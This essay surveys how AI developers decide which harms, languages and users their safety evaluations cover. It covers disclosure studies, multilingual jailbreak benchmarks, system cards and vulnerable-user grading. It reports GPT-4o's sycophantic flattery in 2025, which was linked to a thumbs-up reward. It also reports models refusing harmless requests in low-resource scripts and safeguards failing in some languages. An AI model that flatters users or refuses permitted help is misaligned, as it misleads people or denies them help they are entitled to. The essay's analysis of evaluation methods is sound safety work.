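Reuel and colleagues measured how much developers publish about the harms that such frameworks leave out. They collected 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They then scored the material on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
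- unequal performance for different groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 if it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but too little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to make sense of the result. In the 2026 conference version of the study, developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

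The gap is real, but the two averages aren't quite comparable. Developers' release reports received a score on all seven subjects, including a zero for each one they left out, while an outside study of bias lost no points for ignoring energy use. Two-thirds of the release reports didn't cover bias. The 61 that did averaged about 2.1 on it, calculated from the study's tables. For bias, at least, developers leaving the subject out is a bigger problem than the quality of what they write about it.

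Release reports omitted some other subjects even more often. Ninety-two percent had nothing on working conditions, 83 percent nothing on privacy and 59 percent nothing on environmental impact. Sensitive content was covered most often, but half of the reports left it out.

Combining the study's quarterly figures gives these averages for release reports:

| Period | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
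|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| January to June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| July to September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Reporting on bias declined until the middle of 2025 and then recovered, while environmental reporting did not. The evidence for the recovery covers only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could account for it. The earlier decline is better established, because Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developers. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

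These scores measure reporting, not testing. A developer could test thoroughly for bias, publish nothing and score 0, or describe a poor test in detail and score 3. The researchers also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these deal with subjects like biosecurity. A low score therefore doesn't mean a developer does little safety testing overall.

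The researchers had to choose which harms to include too. They left out effects on society, such as inequality and loss of trust, because these depend on how people use a model. They also rejected other taxonomies as too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to the model's behaviour. These practical reasons resemble a developer's, but because the researchers state them, readers can see that the study doesn't show whether anyone tests for effects on inequality.

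### What developers play down, and why

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

Interviewees said that companies pay close attention to toxic content because an offensive answer can embarrass them and their customers. Such content is also easier to define and measure than most social harms. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

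Difficulty of measurement explains only some of the gaps. Developers used to publish environmental figures, so they can evidently measure those. Bias is more complicated. One interviewee said that there were no evaluations for it because it depends so much on context, yet Rismani and colleagues found 367 measures of fairness. Both could be right if most of those measures are poor, and Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many don't measure what they are supposed to. But a developer who rejects the existing measures has decided that an imperfect test of bias is worse than none, even though developers often accept imperfect tests in other areas.

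Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, and few people outside Europe and North America responded. Still, the interviewees' statements are more believable because they were admitting things that reflect badly on their own industry.

Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They can test a public model for bias, and often do so in more detail than its developer. But they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what the data labellers earned unless the company tells them. The study found no third-party evaluations of working conditions.

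### Comparing the lists with recorded incidents

Another way to judge a list of harms is to compare it with what has already gone wrong. Rao and colleagues did this with model cards, the documents that developers attach to models they share on Hugging Face. Only 14 percent of about 461,000 cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or copies. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the remaining sections.

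One study compared the risks that developers described with 967 risks proposed by researchers, listed in the MIT Risk Repository, and 869 reported cases of harm or failure in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety failures and bias, which together accounted for more than half of the recorded harms. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for less than 15 percent.

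Both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what people choose to do with a model. A fraudster may need only a polite, well-written email from the model, and a developer testing the model in isolation would see nothing wrong with that email.

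The incident database is a useful check, but it shouldn't be the only basis for setting testing priorities. It relies on news reports, so it misses harms that happen slowly or in private, and it can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. Many of the model cards come from individuals, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the largest companies test for.

### The case against taxonomies

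In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that lists of harms are themselves part of the problem, so adding the missing harms may not be enough. Because harms come from a system's use in a particular place, they argue, evaluators who start from a general list will look mainly for what they can detect in the model alone.

Berman and colleagues also object that a list makes very different harms look comparable, as if one could be traded against another, and puts the developer in charge of the trade. In one of their examples, a company that finds its model works badly in an Indigenous language may try to fix this by collecting more recordings and texts. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including their language, than about having better language technology. The company would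 have reduced one harm on its list by causing another, and Berman and colleagues argue that the community should make that choice.

One proposal is to set up governance first, with affected communities taking part in decisions and monitoring systems in use. It leaves the practical details open, and it works better for harms that people can notice and reverse than for those that need preventing before release.

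Lists make omissions visible, an advantage that Berman and colleagues don't discuss. Reuel and colleagues could count the reports that ignored working conditions only because working conditions were on their list. Berman and colleagues accept that taxonomies can be useful to a community that already has a say. Their argument is strongest against a developer that both writes the list and decides which harms on it matter most.

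### The sycophancy episode

A company can also fail to test for a harm it already knows about. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

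According to that account, the company ran automated tests of the update's skills in areas such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that covered malicious requests and questions about suicide and health. It also checked for the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework where relevant. Experienced staff tried the model, and a small share of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

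None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can score well on user approval. OpenAI also thought its training had contributed to the problem. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

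Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' opinions. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to give more weight to hands-on checks. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

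OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without a scientific breakthrough. It already had a written rule against sycophancy, research under way on related problems, and testers who sensed that something was wrong, but it had no sycophancy test whose result could stop the release. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, so it may be incomplete, but it is far more detailed than what companies usually publish about a test they didn't run.

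### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

People who want to put catastrophic risks first have a strong argument, which is that some harms can't be reversed. Once an engineered virus had begun to spread, nobody could withdraw it the way OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days. Society can learn from everyday harms as they occur, through complaints, lawsuits and new products, but it isn't safe to learn about pandemics this way, so somebody has to test for the danger in advance.

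Scale also matters. A one in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. By that measure, the risk would deserve as much attention as a harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, even if it kills no one in most years.

People who put everyday harms first can reply that nobody knows the probability in this calculation. If it is one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 100 a year, and if it is one in 1,000, they rise to 10,000. The ranking therefore depends on a guess, and the companies making the guess also build the models. Everyday harms already have victims, so researchers can check whether a test for fraud or bias predicts what happens to them, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

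The best argument for testing for uncertain harms is that tests replace guesses with evidence. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity risks when its models were much weaker, so when Astra reached the highest threshold, the company had a definition of the danger and a rule that required stronger safeguards. Agreeing on these after the model existed would have been much harder.

Supporters of everyday testing can accept all of this and still deny that the two kinds of testing compete much. Virus specialists wouldn't be studying bias in job applications if they weren't testing for biological risks, and outsiders can do much of the work on bias if they have access to the model. The two kinds of testing compete more for the attention of a company's senior staff, who have limited time before a release, and at small developers with few testers.

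The irreversibility of catastrophic harms is a good reason to give tests for them priority for testing time and the power to block a release, but a much weaker reason to leave everyday harms out of the published results. For example, reporting how much electricity it used to train a model doesn't make a company less prepared for a biological attack, and several developers used to report this figure.

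## Which languages get tested

A company that has decided to test for fraud or self-harm must also choose which languages to test in. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Public tests for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, are especially concentrated in English.

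A bigger benchmark doesn't necessarily cover more languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks. MultiJail has 3,150 prompts in 10 languages, including Swahili and Javanese. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts, but only in five widely used European languages.

Researchers have started to fill the gap for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models. There is now enough safety alignment research on these languages for a systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The benchmarks it cites include one built for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia.

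### The choices inside a multilingual test

After choosing the languages, evaluators have to decide where the prompts will come from. Most translate an English set, which is cheap and lets them put the same request to the model in every language. But translators make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and the checkers found notable problems in 11 percent. In one, a question about hot-wiring a car had been translated as a question about warming one, so a model can lose marks for answering a harmless question.

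Even a perfectly translated test can miss harms that depend on local knowledge. Suppose a landlord in India asks a chatbot for an advert that welcomes only tenants with certain surnames. Surnames there can indicate caste, so the advert could shut out Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, without mentioning them. A test translated from English about racist housing adverts wouldn't include this request, and a grader who didn't recognise the surnames would probably pass the answer.

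People who know a place can find such harms. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise run by Singapore's government in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages and elicited over 1,000 stereotypes. *BabelSafe* (2026) instead derives its harms from each region's regulations, with prompts written directly in each language. Prompts written separately no longer match across languages, so if a model does worse in Thai than in Korean, the Thai prompts may simply have been harder.

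Evaluators also choose which harms to test in each language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) objects that existing multilingual benchmarks treat safety as a yes-or-no question of whether the model refuses. Such a test can't detect flattery, which was the problem with GPT-4o in 2025, and it also misses unnecessary refusals. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that some models refuse harmless requests in low-resource scripts, so people who write in those scripts get less help than English speakers do.

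The grader is usually another language model, since hiring fluent people for every language is expensive. If the grader reads some languages badly, its mistakes will look like differences in safety between languages.

Evaluators can average the results or show each language separately. An average can hide one very weak language, while separate figures can mislead if each rests on only a few prompts. Agreement rates are also easy to misread. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 12 Indic languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers and report that safety judgments on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. If that figure counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agreed, it is less alarming than it looks. If each language independently produced the usual result 84 percent of the time, all 12 would agree on about 12 percent of prompts.

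### What system cards report

Developers differ in how much they disclose about these choices. Of three cards from August and September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more specific than OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The table shows practice in late summer, and newer models have come out since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

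| Card | Languages named | Harms covered | Translation method | Separate results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 16 policy areas, with all seven languages in the test set | Not given with the results | No, one rate for all seven |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None in the sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks | Self-harm, violence and others, with no breakdown by language | Not given in those sections | None in those sections |
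| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | "Multiple languages" in the multilingual safety entry | Google's safety policies | Not given in that entry | No, one figure for the change since the last model |

Anthropic lists the languages it used for single requests, but it doesn't name the languages of its longer test conversations where it reports those results. On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67 percent of the time without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and 99.53 percent with them. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 94.67 percent rate could come from scores of 99 percent in six languages and about 69 percent in the seventh. Nothing in the card suggests so large a gap, but the pooled rate doesn't rule it out.

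The list leaves out Spanish, which has several times as many speakers as Korean. Anthropic doesn't explain its choice of languages where it reports the results. But the choice isn't hidden by the definition used earlier, because any Spanish speaker can see the omission and ask about it.

OpenAI may well test in many languages, since it builds some of its evaluations from real conversations and people use ChatGPT all over the world, but its results don't show which languages those conversations were in. Google discloses even less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a multilingual safety score 5.45 percentage points better than the previous model's. Violations could have fallen from 6 percent to almost none or from 40 percent to about 35, and the improvement could have come from one language or from all of them.

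### Capability is not safety

Developers also publish scores for how well their models perform in other languages. Anthropic's card has a separate section for two such tests, GMMLU and MILU, which measure how many knowledge questions a model answers correctly. A high score in Hindi is good for Hindi speakers, but it doesn't show whether the model will refuse to help a fraudster who writes in Hindi. A model fluent in Hindi could be more useful to the fraudster.

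Poor fluency can also distort a safety test. In a privacy test by several governments' institutes, described below, evaluators asked a model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The model replied with an incoherent, invented story about a film star, switching between Telugu and English. The reply neither leaked private information nor protected anyone's privacy, so the evaluators added a third label for cases that were neither safe nor unsafe.

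*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* separates a model's preferences from its grammar by making the model choose between fixed answers and measuring how strongly it prefers each one. This also makes the test less like what people see when they use a chatbot.

### When English is the weakest language

Many researchers have found that safeguards get worse outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 16 GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's prompts ten times in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so responses.

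A raw failure rate can't show whether a model is unsafe, a language is hard for every model, or a particular prompt causes trouble in that language. To separate these, the researchers borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to distinguish a student's ability from a question's difficulty. Their equation for the probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

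- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in the language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts and models.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ is a function that turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

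In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. In an invented example where α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 1, the model has an 88 percent chance of responding safely in English. If γ and τ are each 0.5 in Swahili and δ is zero, the chance falls to 73 percent. The raw numbers would show only the drop, but with the equation the researchers can attribute half of the added difficulty to Swahili in general and half to the prompt. They can estimate these values because every model answers the same prompts in every language. They also need some prompts that are about equally hard in every language, and they picked 40 using a rule of thumb that they admit is imperfect.

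GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones.

The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the questions. They found incomprehension in only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses, too few to explain the difference. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from configurations that did worst in English and confirmed the grades.

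Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at a different setting, so they are not 22 independent cases. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this group included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. The researchers take this as evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Grok. It also suggests that the weakest language depends partly on the prompts. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal, and they tested no open-source models.

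Other findings support the usual worry about low-resource languages. Models were less consistent in them, sometimes giving in to a request they had refused at another attempt. In Javanese, 44 percent of the prompts outside the comparison set were harder than in English after allowing for the language's general difficulty, compared with 17 to 27 percent in most of the other languages. Prompts about theft and weapons caused more of these problems than prompts about discrimination. Bad translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation, although it produced some of the most extreme cases.

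*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives further reason not to rely on English results. The paper examines the signal inside models that accompanies a refusal. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, this signal had less than 10 percent of its English strength in most combinations of model and language, even though the models represented literal and culturally adapted versions of a prompt as nearly the same in meaning. A weak signal is less direct evidence than an unsafe answer, but it is what one would expect if developers had done most of the refusal training in English.

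Evaluators cannot know which languages a model's safeguards are weakest in without testing. An evaluator who had tested GPT models only in English would have missed their weaker languages. One who assumed that safeguards always decline outside English, and tested only Bengali and Swahili, would have missed Grok's worst results.

Statistical models can help a little with untested languages. Zhang and colleagues withheld one language from their statistical model, then used the model to predict which responses in that language were safe. It ranked a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one about 87.5 percent of the time. This is useful for guessing which prompts will lead to unsafe responses. But the ranking can be right even when the predicted overall failure rate is wrong, so it doesn't show whether an AI model is safe enough in that language.

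### The government institutes' joint test

The international network of government institutes has tried to work out a common method. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test led by Singapore's institute, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The test covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

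The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts using human translators and machine translation, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A third model graded the responses, and people then graded them again.

Human graders judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results outside English were usually slightly worse, but within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. The difference varied by type of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and at least one model responded acceptably only around 50 percent of the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. For privacy, the models did worse in English, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model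 and 14 points below for the other.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on 5 percent or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. These disagreements are as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to detect. With only the automated grades, the institutes couldn't have told whether a difference in the Japanese results came from the model or the grader.

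Zhang and colleagues' results also call for some caution. Their automated grader agreed with people on 93 to 97 percent of a sample of 300 responses, but native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali ones. The checkers used Google Translate for the other non-English languages.

The Cantonese test showed that evaluators have to choose a place as well as a language. Canada's institute wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

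Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one run per language, had few people grade each language, and tested some languages with only part of the prompt set. The two models are also far less capable than today's best, so the test is more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current systems.

### Which languages should come first

The institutes wanted a mix of high- and low-resource languages and chose from those their own experts spoke well. That is a sensible way to start, but it left out Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, which other rules might have included.

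In this invented example, a company can afford to test one more language, and the failure rates are guesses:

| Language | Speakers | Users of the product | Guessed failure rate | Users × failure rate | Available graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 2 million | 4% | 80,000 | 1 |
| B | 120 million | 12 million | 2% | 240,000 | 3 |
| C | 60 million | 5 million | 10% | 500,000 | 0 |
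| D | 5 million | 1 million | 6% | 60,000 | 8 |

The company would test language A if it chose by number of speakers, B by number of users, C by expected risk and D by availability of graders. Each rule favours some people over others. Counting speakers gives each speaker equal weight but will probably never reach a small language. Counting users protects the people already exposed to the product, but a language may have few users because the product works badly in it.

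Expected risk has the advantage of combining exposure with danger, but calculating it requires a failure rate, which the test is supposed to measure. If the company had guessed the rates by assuming that safeguards are weakest in low-resource languages, Grok's results suggest it could have been wrong.

The right choice of languages also depends on who could be harmed. If a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm, the victims are its users, so the number of users in each language matters a lot. If it helps someone plan an attack, the victims could be anywhere, and the attacker can choose the language with the weakest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing resistance to deliberate misuse in more languages, including ones that few customers use.

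The forum proposes three tiers: thorough testing in a set of high-priority languages, basic testing in a larger set, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. This is better than a single cut-off if the lowest tier includes some real testing. A company could run a small screening test in many languages and then study the worst results closely. It would have to repeat each prompt several times because model outputs are less consistent in low-resource languages.

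Graders would still be hard to find. The forum points out that testing for weapons risks takes people who know both the language and the science, and that dangerous material could leak through each extra translator or translation service. Export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts. These are strong reasons to test such risks in fewer languages, but they apply much less to tests for stereotypes or bad medical advice, whose prompts are rarely dangerous in themselves.

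The forum suggests that government institutes, which know their own countries, recruit the experts and provide secure facilities. It also wants more investment in training people for this work. Without that investment, evaluators who choose languages based on the graders they already have will keep leaving out language C.

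## Which people get considered

Two people who speak the same language can need different answers to the same question. An answer can also affect someone who never sees it, such as a woman whose boyfriend asks a chatbot how to track her phone without her knowing. A grader then decides whether an answer that helps him counts as harmful.

An evaluation can leave people out in any of these roles. If it measures only whether users like the answers, it ignores the girlfriend. If it includes her but all the graders think couples should be free to check on each other, it still misses the harm.

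When developers consider harm to people other than the user, they mostly test for malicious requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports scores for violent and non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and hate, all of which can have victims who never use ChatGPT. But well-meaning users can hurt other people too, as when a father misreads a chatbot's advice about fever medicine and gives his daughter the wrong dose.

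### How a test represents a user

Evaluators can represent users in roughly four ways.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| No profile: a prompt with nothing about its sender | Answers that are dangerous for almost anyone | Answers that are dangerous only for some people |
| Stated profile: a description of the user | Advice that is bad for someone in that position | How people really describe themselves |
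| Simulated conversation: another model plays the user | Problems that appear as the user reacts | Anything the simulated user does unrealistically |
| Real participants | What people do with the answers | Small groups, and harms too serious to risk |

A test shows whether a model uses a person's stated profile only if both the model and the grader read it. If only the grader reads it, the test shows whether an answer happens to suit a person the model had no information about.

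Studying real people is the most direct method, but no responsible researcher would let an untested model advise suicidal people to see how many it harms. Simulated users avoid that problem. Anthropic's guidance *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls them "useful but imperfect". It asks evaluators to explain how a simulation may differ from real behaviour and to check it against real use where they can.

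### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a grader's knowledge of the user changes a safety score. They chose health and personal finance because many people ask chatbots about both and the right advice depends heavily on the person. Each domain had four themes, such as managing debt or buying a home. They used about 2,700 Reddit posts to produce six questions per theme that anyone might ask.

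They then paid people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 standard facts. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness or difficulty using technology. The researchers kept three profiles for each level in each theme, for a total of 72.

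GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It graded the same answers for a generic user and for the people in the profiles.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Finance score with the profile | Health score with the profile |
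|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | About 5 | About the same as without it | About 4 |
| High | About 5 | About 3 | About 3 |

A 5 on this scale means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The pattern was similar for all three models. When the grader had no profile, its generic scores were close to those for people with few or moderate problems, which suggests it graded as if the user were such a person. An evaluator who publishes only the generic score has chosen such a person as the standard user, probably without noticing.

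### One profile worked through

Kempermann and colleagues illustrate their profiles with an income of $35,000 and a credit card debt of $15,000. The rest of this example is invented. A woman with that income and debt takes home $2,400 a month and spends $2,200 on rent, food and treatment for a chronic illness. Her card charges 24 percent interest a year. She asks a chatbot how to get out of debt, and it tells her to stop using the card and put whatever she has left each month toward the balance.

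That advice is good for someone with $1,000 to spare. But this woman has $200 to spare and owes about $300 a month in interest, so her debt would grow by $100 in the first month even if she followed it. A safer answer would suggest a nonprofit credit counsellor or explain how to ask the lender for a lower rate. A grader who knew nothing about her would have little reason to mark down the first answer.

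She could solve part of the problem by telling the chatbot more, and the researchers tested this next. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the questions and collected new answers. In one version, they ordered the facts by how relevant professionals considered them to safe advice. In the other, they ordered them by how likely regular chatbot users, 100 per theme, said they would be to mention them.

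The extra facts raised the most vulnerable users' scores from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point lower than the scores a grader without the profile gave. The order made no significant difference, because the two groups largely agreed. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

The gap may remain because the models needed some of the nine facts they still didn't have, or because they used the five they had poorly. Or perhaps no general advice is very safe for a person with that many problems, in which case a low score is only partly due to the model. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

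Kempermann and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers, and did not check o3's grades against those of human experts. The professionals had to describe the risks of bad advice for each client before filling in the profile, so some drop in the scores was likely. A grader that reads about a client's debts and illness may also give almost any answer a lower score. The study is good evidence that a score depends on which user the answer is graded for, but much weaker evidence of how often vulnerable people get dangerous advice.

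### Tests for teenagers and people in distress

OpenAI has widened the range of people it tests for. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, after the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The August 2026 card was the first to include tests specifically for users under 18. In September, OpenAI released another benchmark, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It developed this benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts because most earlier tests focused on emergencies.

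OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on October 7, has separate sections on tests for users under 18, MentalHealthBench, and tests with simulated users in mental health conversations. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out later that month. These tests now seem to be a routine part of OpenAI's releases.

| Test | Whom it represents | What it measures |
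|---|---|---|
| Under-18 tests | Users whom OpenAI knows or believes to be under 18 | Whether the model keeps to stricter rules on six subjects |
| Simulated users | People in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm | The share of the model's replies that break no safety policy |
| MentalHealthBench | People with everyday stress or relationship problems, or who are supporting someone else, as well as people in crisis | Whether answers are helpful as well as safe |

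The six subjects in the under-18 tests are self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.81 on eating disorders, up from 0.64 for the model it replaced. It still failed about one case in five. OpenAI builds these tests from unusually difficult conversations, so ordinary teenagers would see failures much less often. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

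The simulated users produced a more worrying result in August. In conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9 percent of its replies, compared with 3.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses in a trial with real users. It released the model and promised to investigate. The simulated users, which OpenAI had made adversarial, may have exaggerated the problem, or the trial may have included too few people in serious distress to reveal it. OpenAI had to decide which evidence to trust, and people at risk of self-harm had the most to lose if it chose wrongly.

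### Who is still missing

The under-18 tests can't show what happens to teenagers whose accounts ChatGPT misclassifies as adult. OpenAI tested Astra with the under-18 protections switched on. OpenAI turns those protections on for accounts it knows or predicts belong to teenagers, using clues such as stated age, activity times and conversation topics.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that none of the accounts testers registered as adults switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI could make its age prediction more sensitive, but it would then mistake more adults for children. This tradeoff is another case of inductive risk, and the under-18 scores don't reflect how OpenAI has settled it.

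The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August. It found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, the chatbot failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health cases where the institute thought it should. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" by its own standards, a stricter test than comparing it with the previous model. The institute takes industry money, including from some companies whose products it tests, but says it fully controls its results.

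Younger children are missing too. The teen version is for ages 13 to 17, although the institute's survey found that 40 percent of all 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT. The August card also has no section for older people or for people with intellectual disabilities, who may be easier to mislead. MentalHealthBench includes users who are supporting someone else, but that person appears only as the user describes them.

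### Harm from refusing to help

Testing whether a product is safe for a vulnerable group can also make the product worse for that group. If evaluators count only harmful answers, a developer can improve a model's score by making it refuse more often. A teenager who asks how to help a friend who has stopped eating might then get no help.

Anthropic asks evaluators to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, which includes hedging on questions the model should answer. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones. Model A refuses all 200. Model B helps with three of the harmful requests and 95 of the legitimate ones. A test that counts only harmful help would rank A first, even though A helped none of the people with legitimate requests.

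Anthropic also wants evaluators to separate mild cases from severe ones. Severity affects the comparison because three answers that encourage dieting are much less harmful than three that describe methods of suicide. To avoid answers of the second kind, many people would reasonably prefer a model that refuses too much. No scoring method can determine how many needless refusals would be justified to prevent one dangerous answer, so an evaluation that combines the two in one number should state the ratio it uses.

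OpenAI found fewer needless refusals in Astra than in earlier models, but it reported this only for requests in general. Its under-18 scores measure how well the model keeps to the rules for teenagers, so those scores alone can't show whether teenagers are getting less help with legitimate questions.

### Whose judgment counts as the right answer

Someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and people often disagree. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help trafficking children marked the top.

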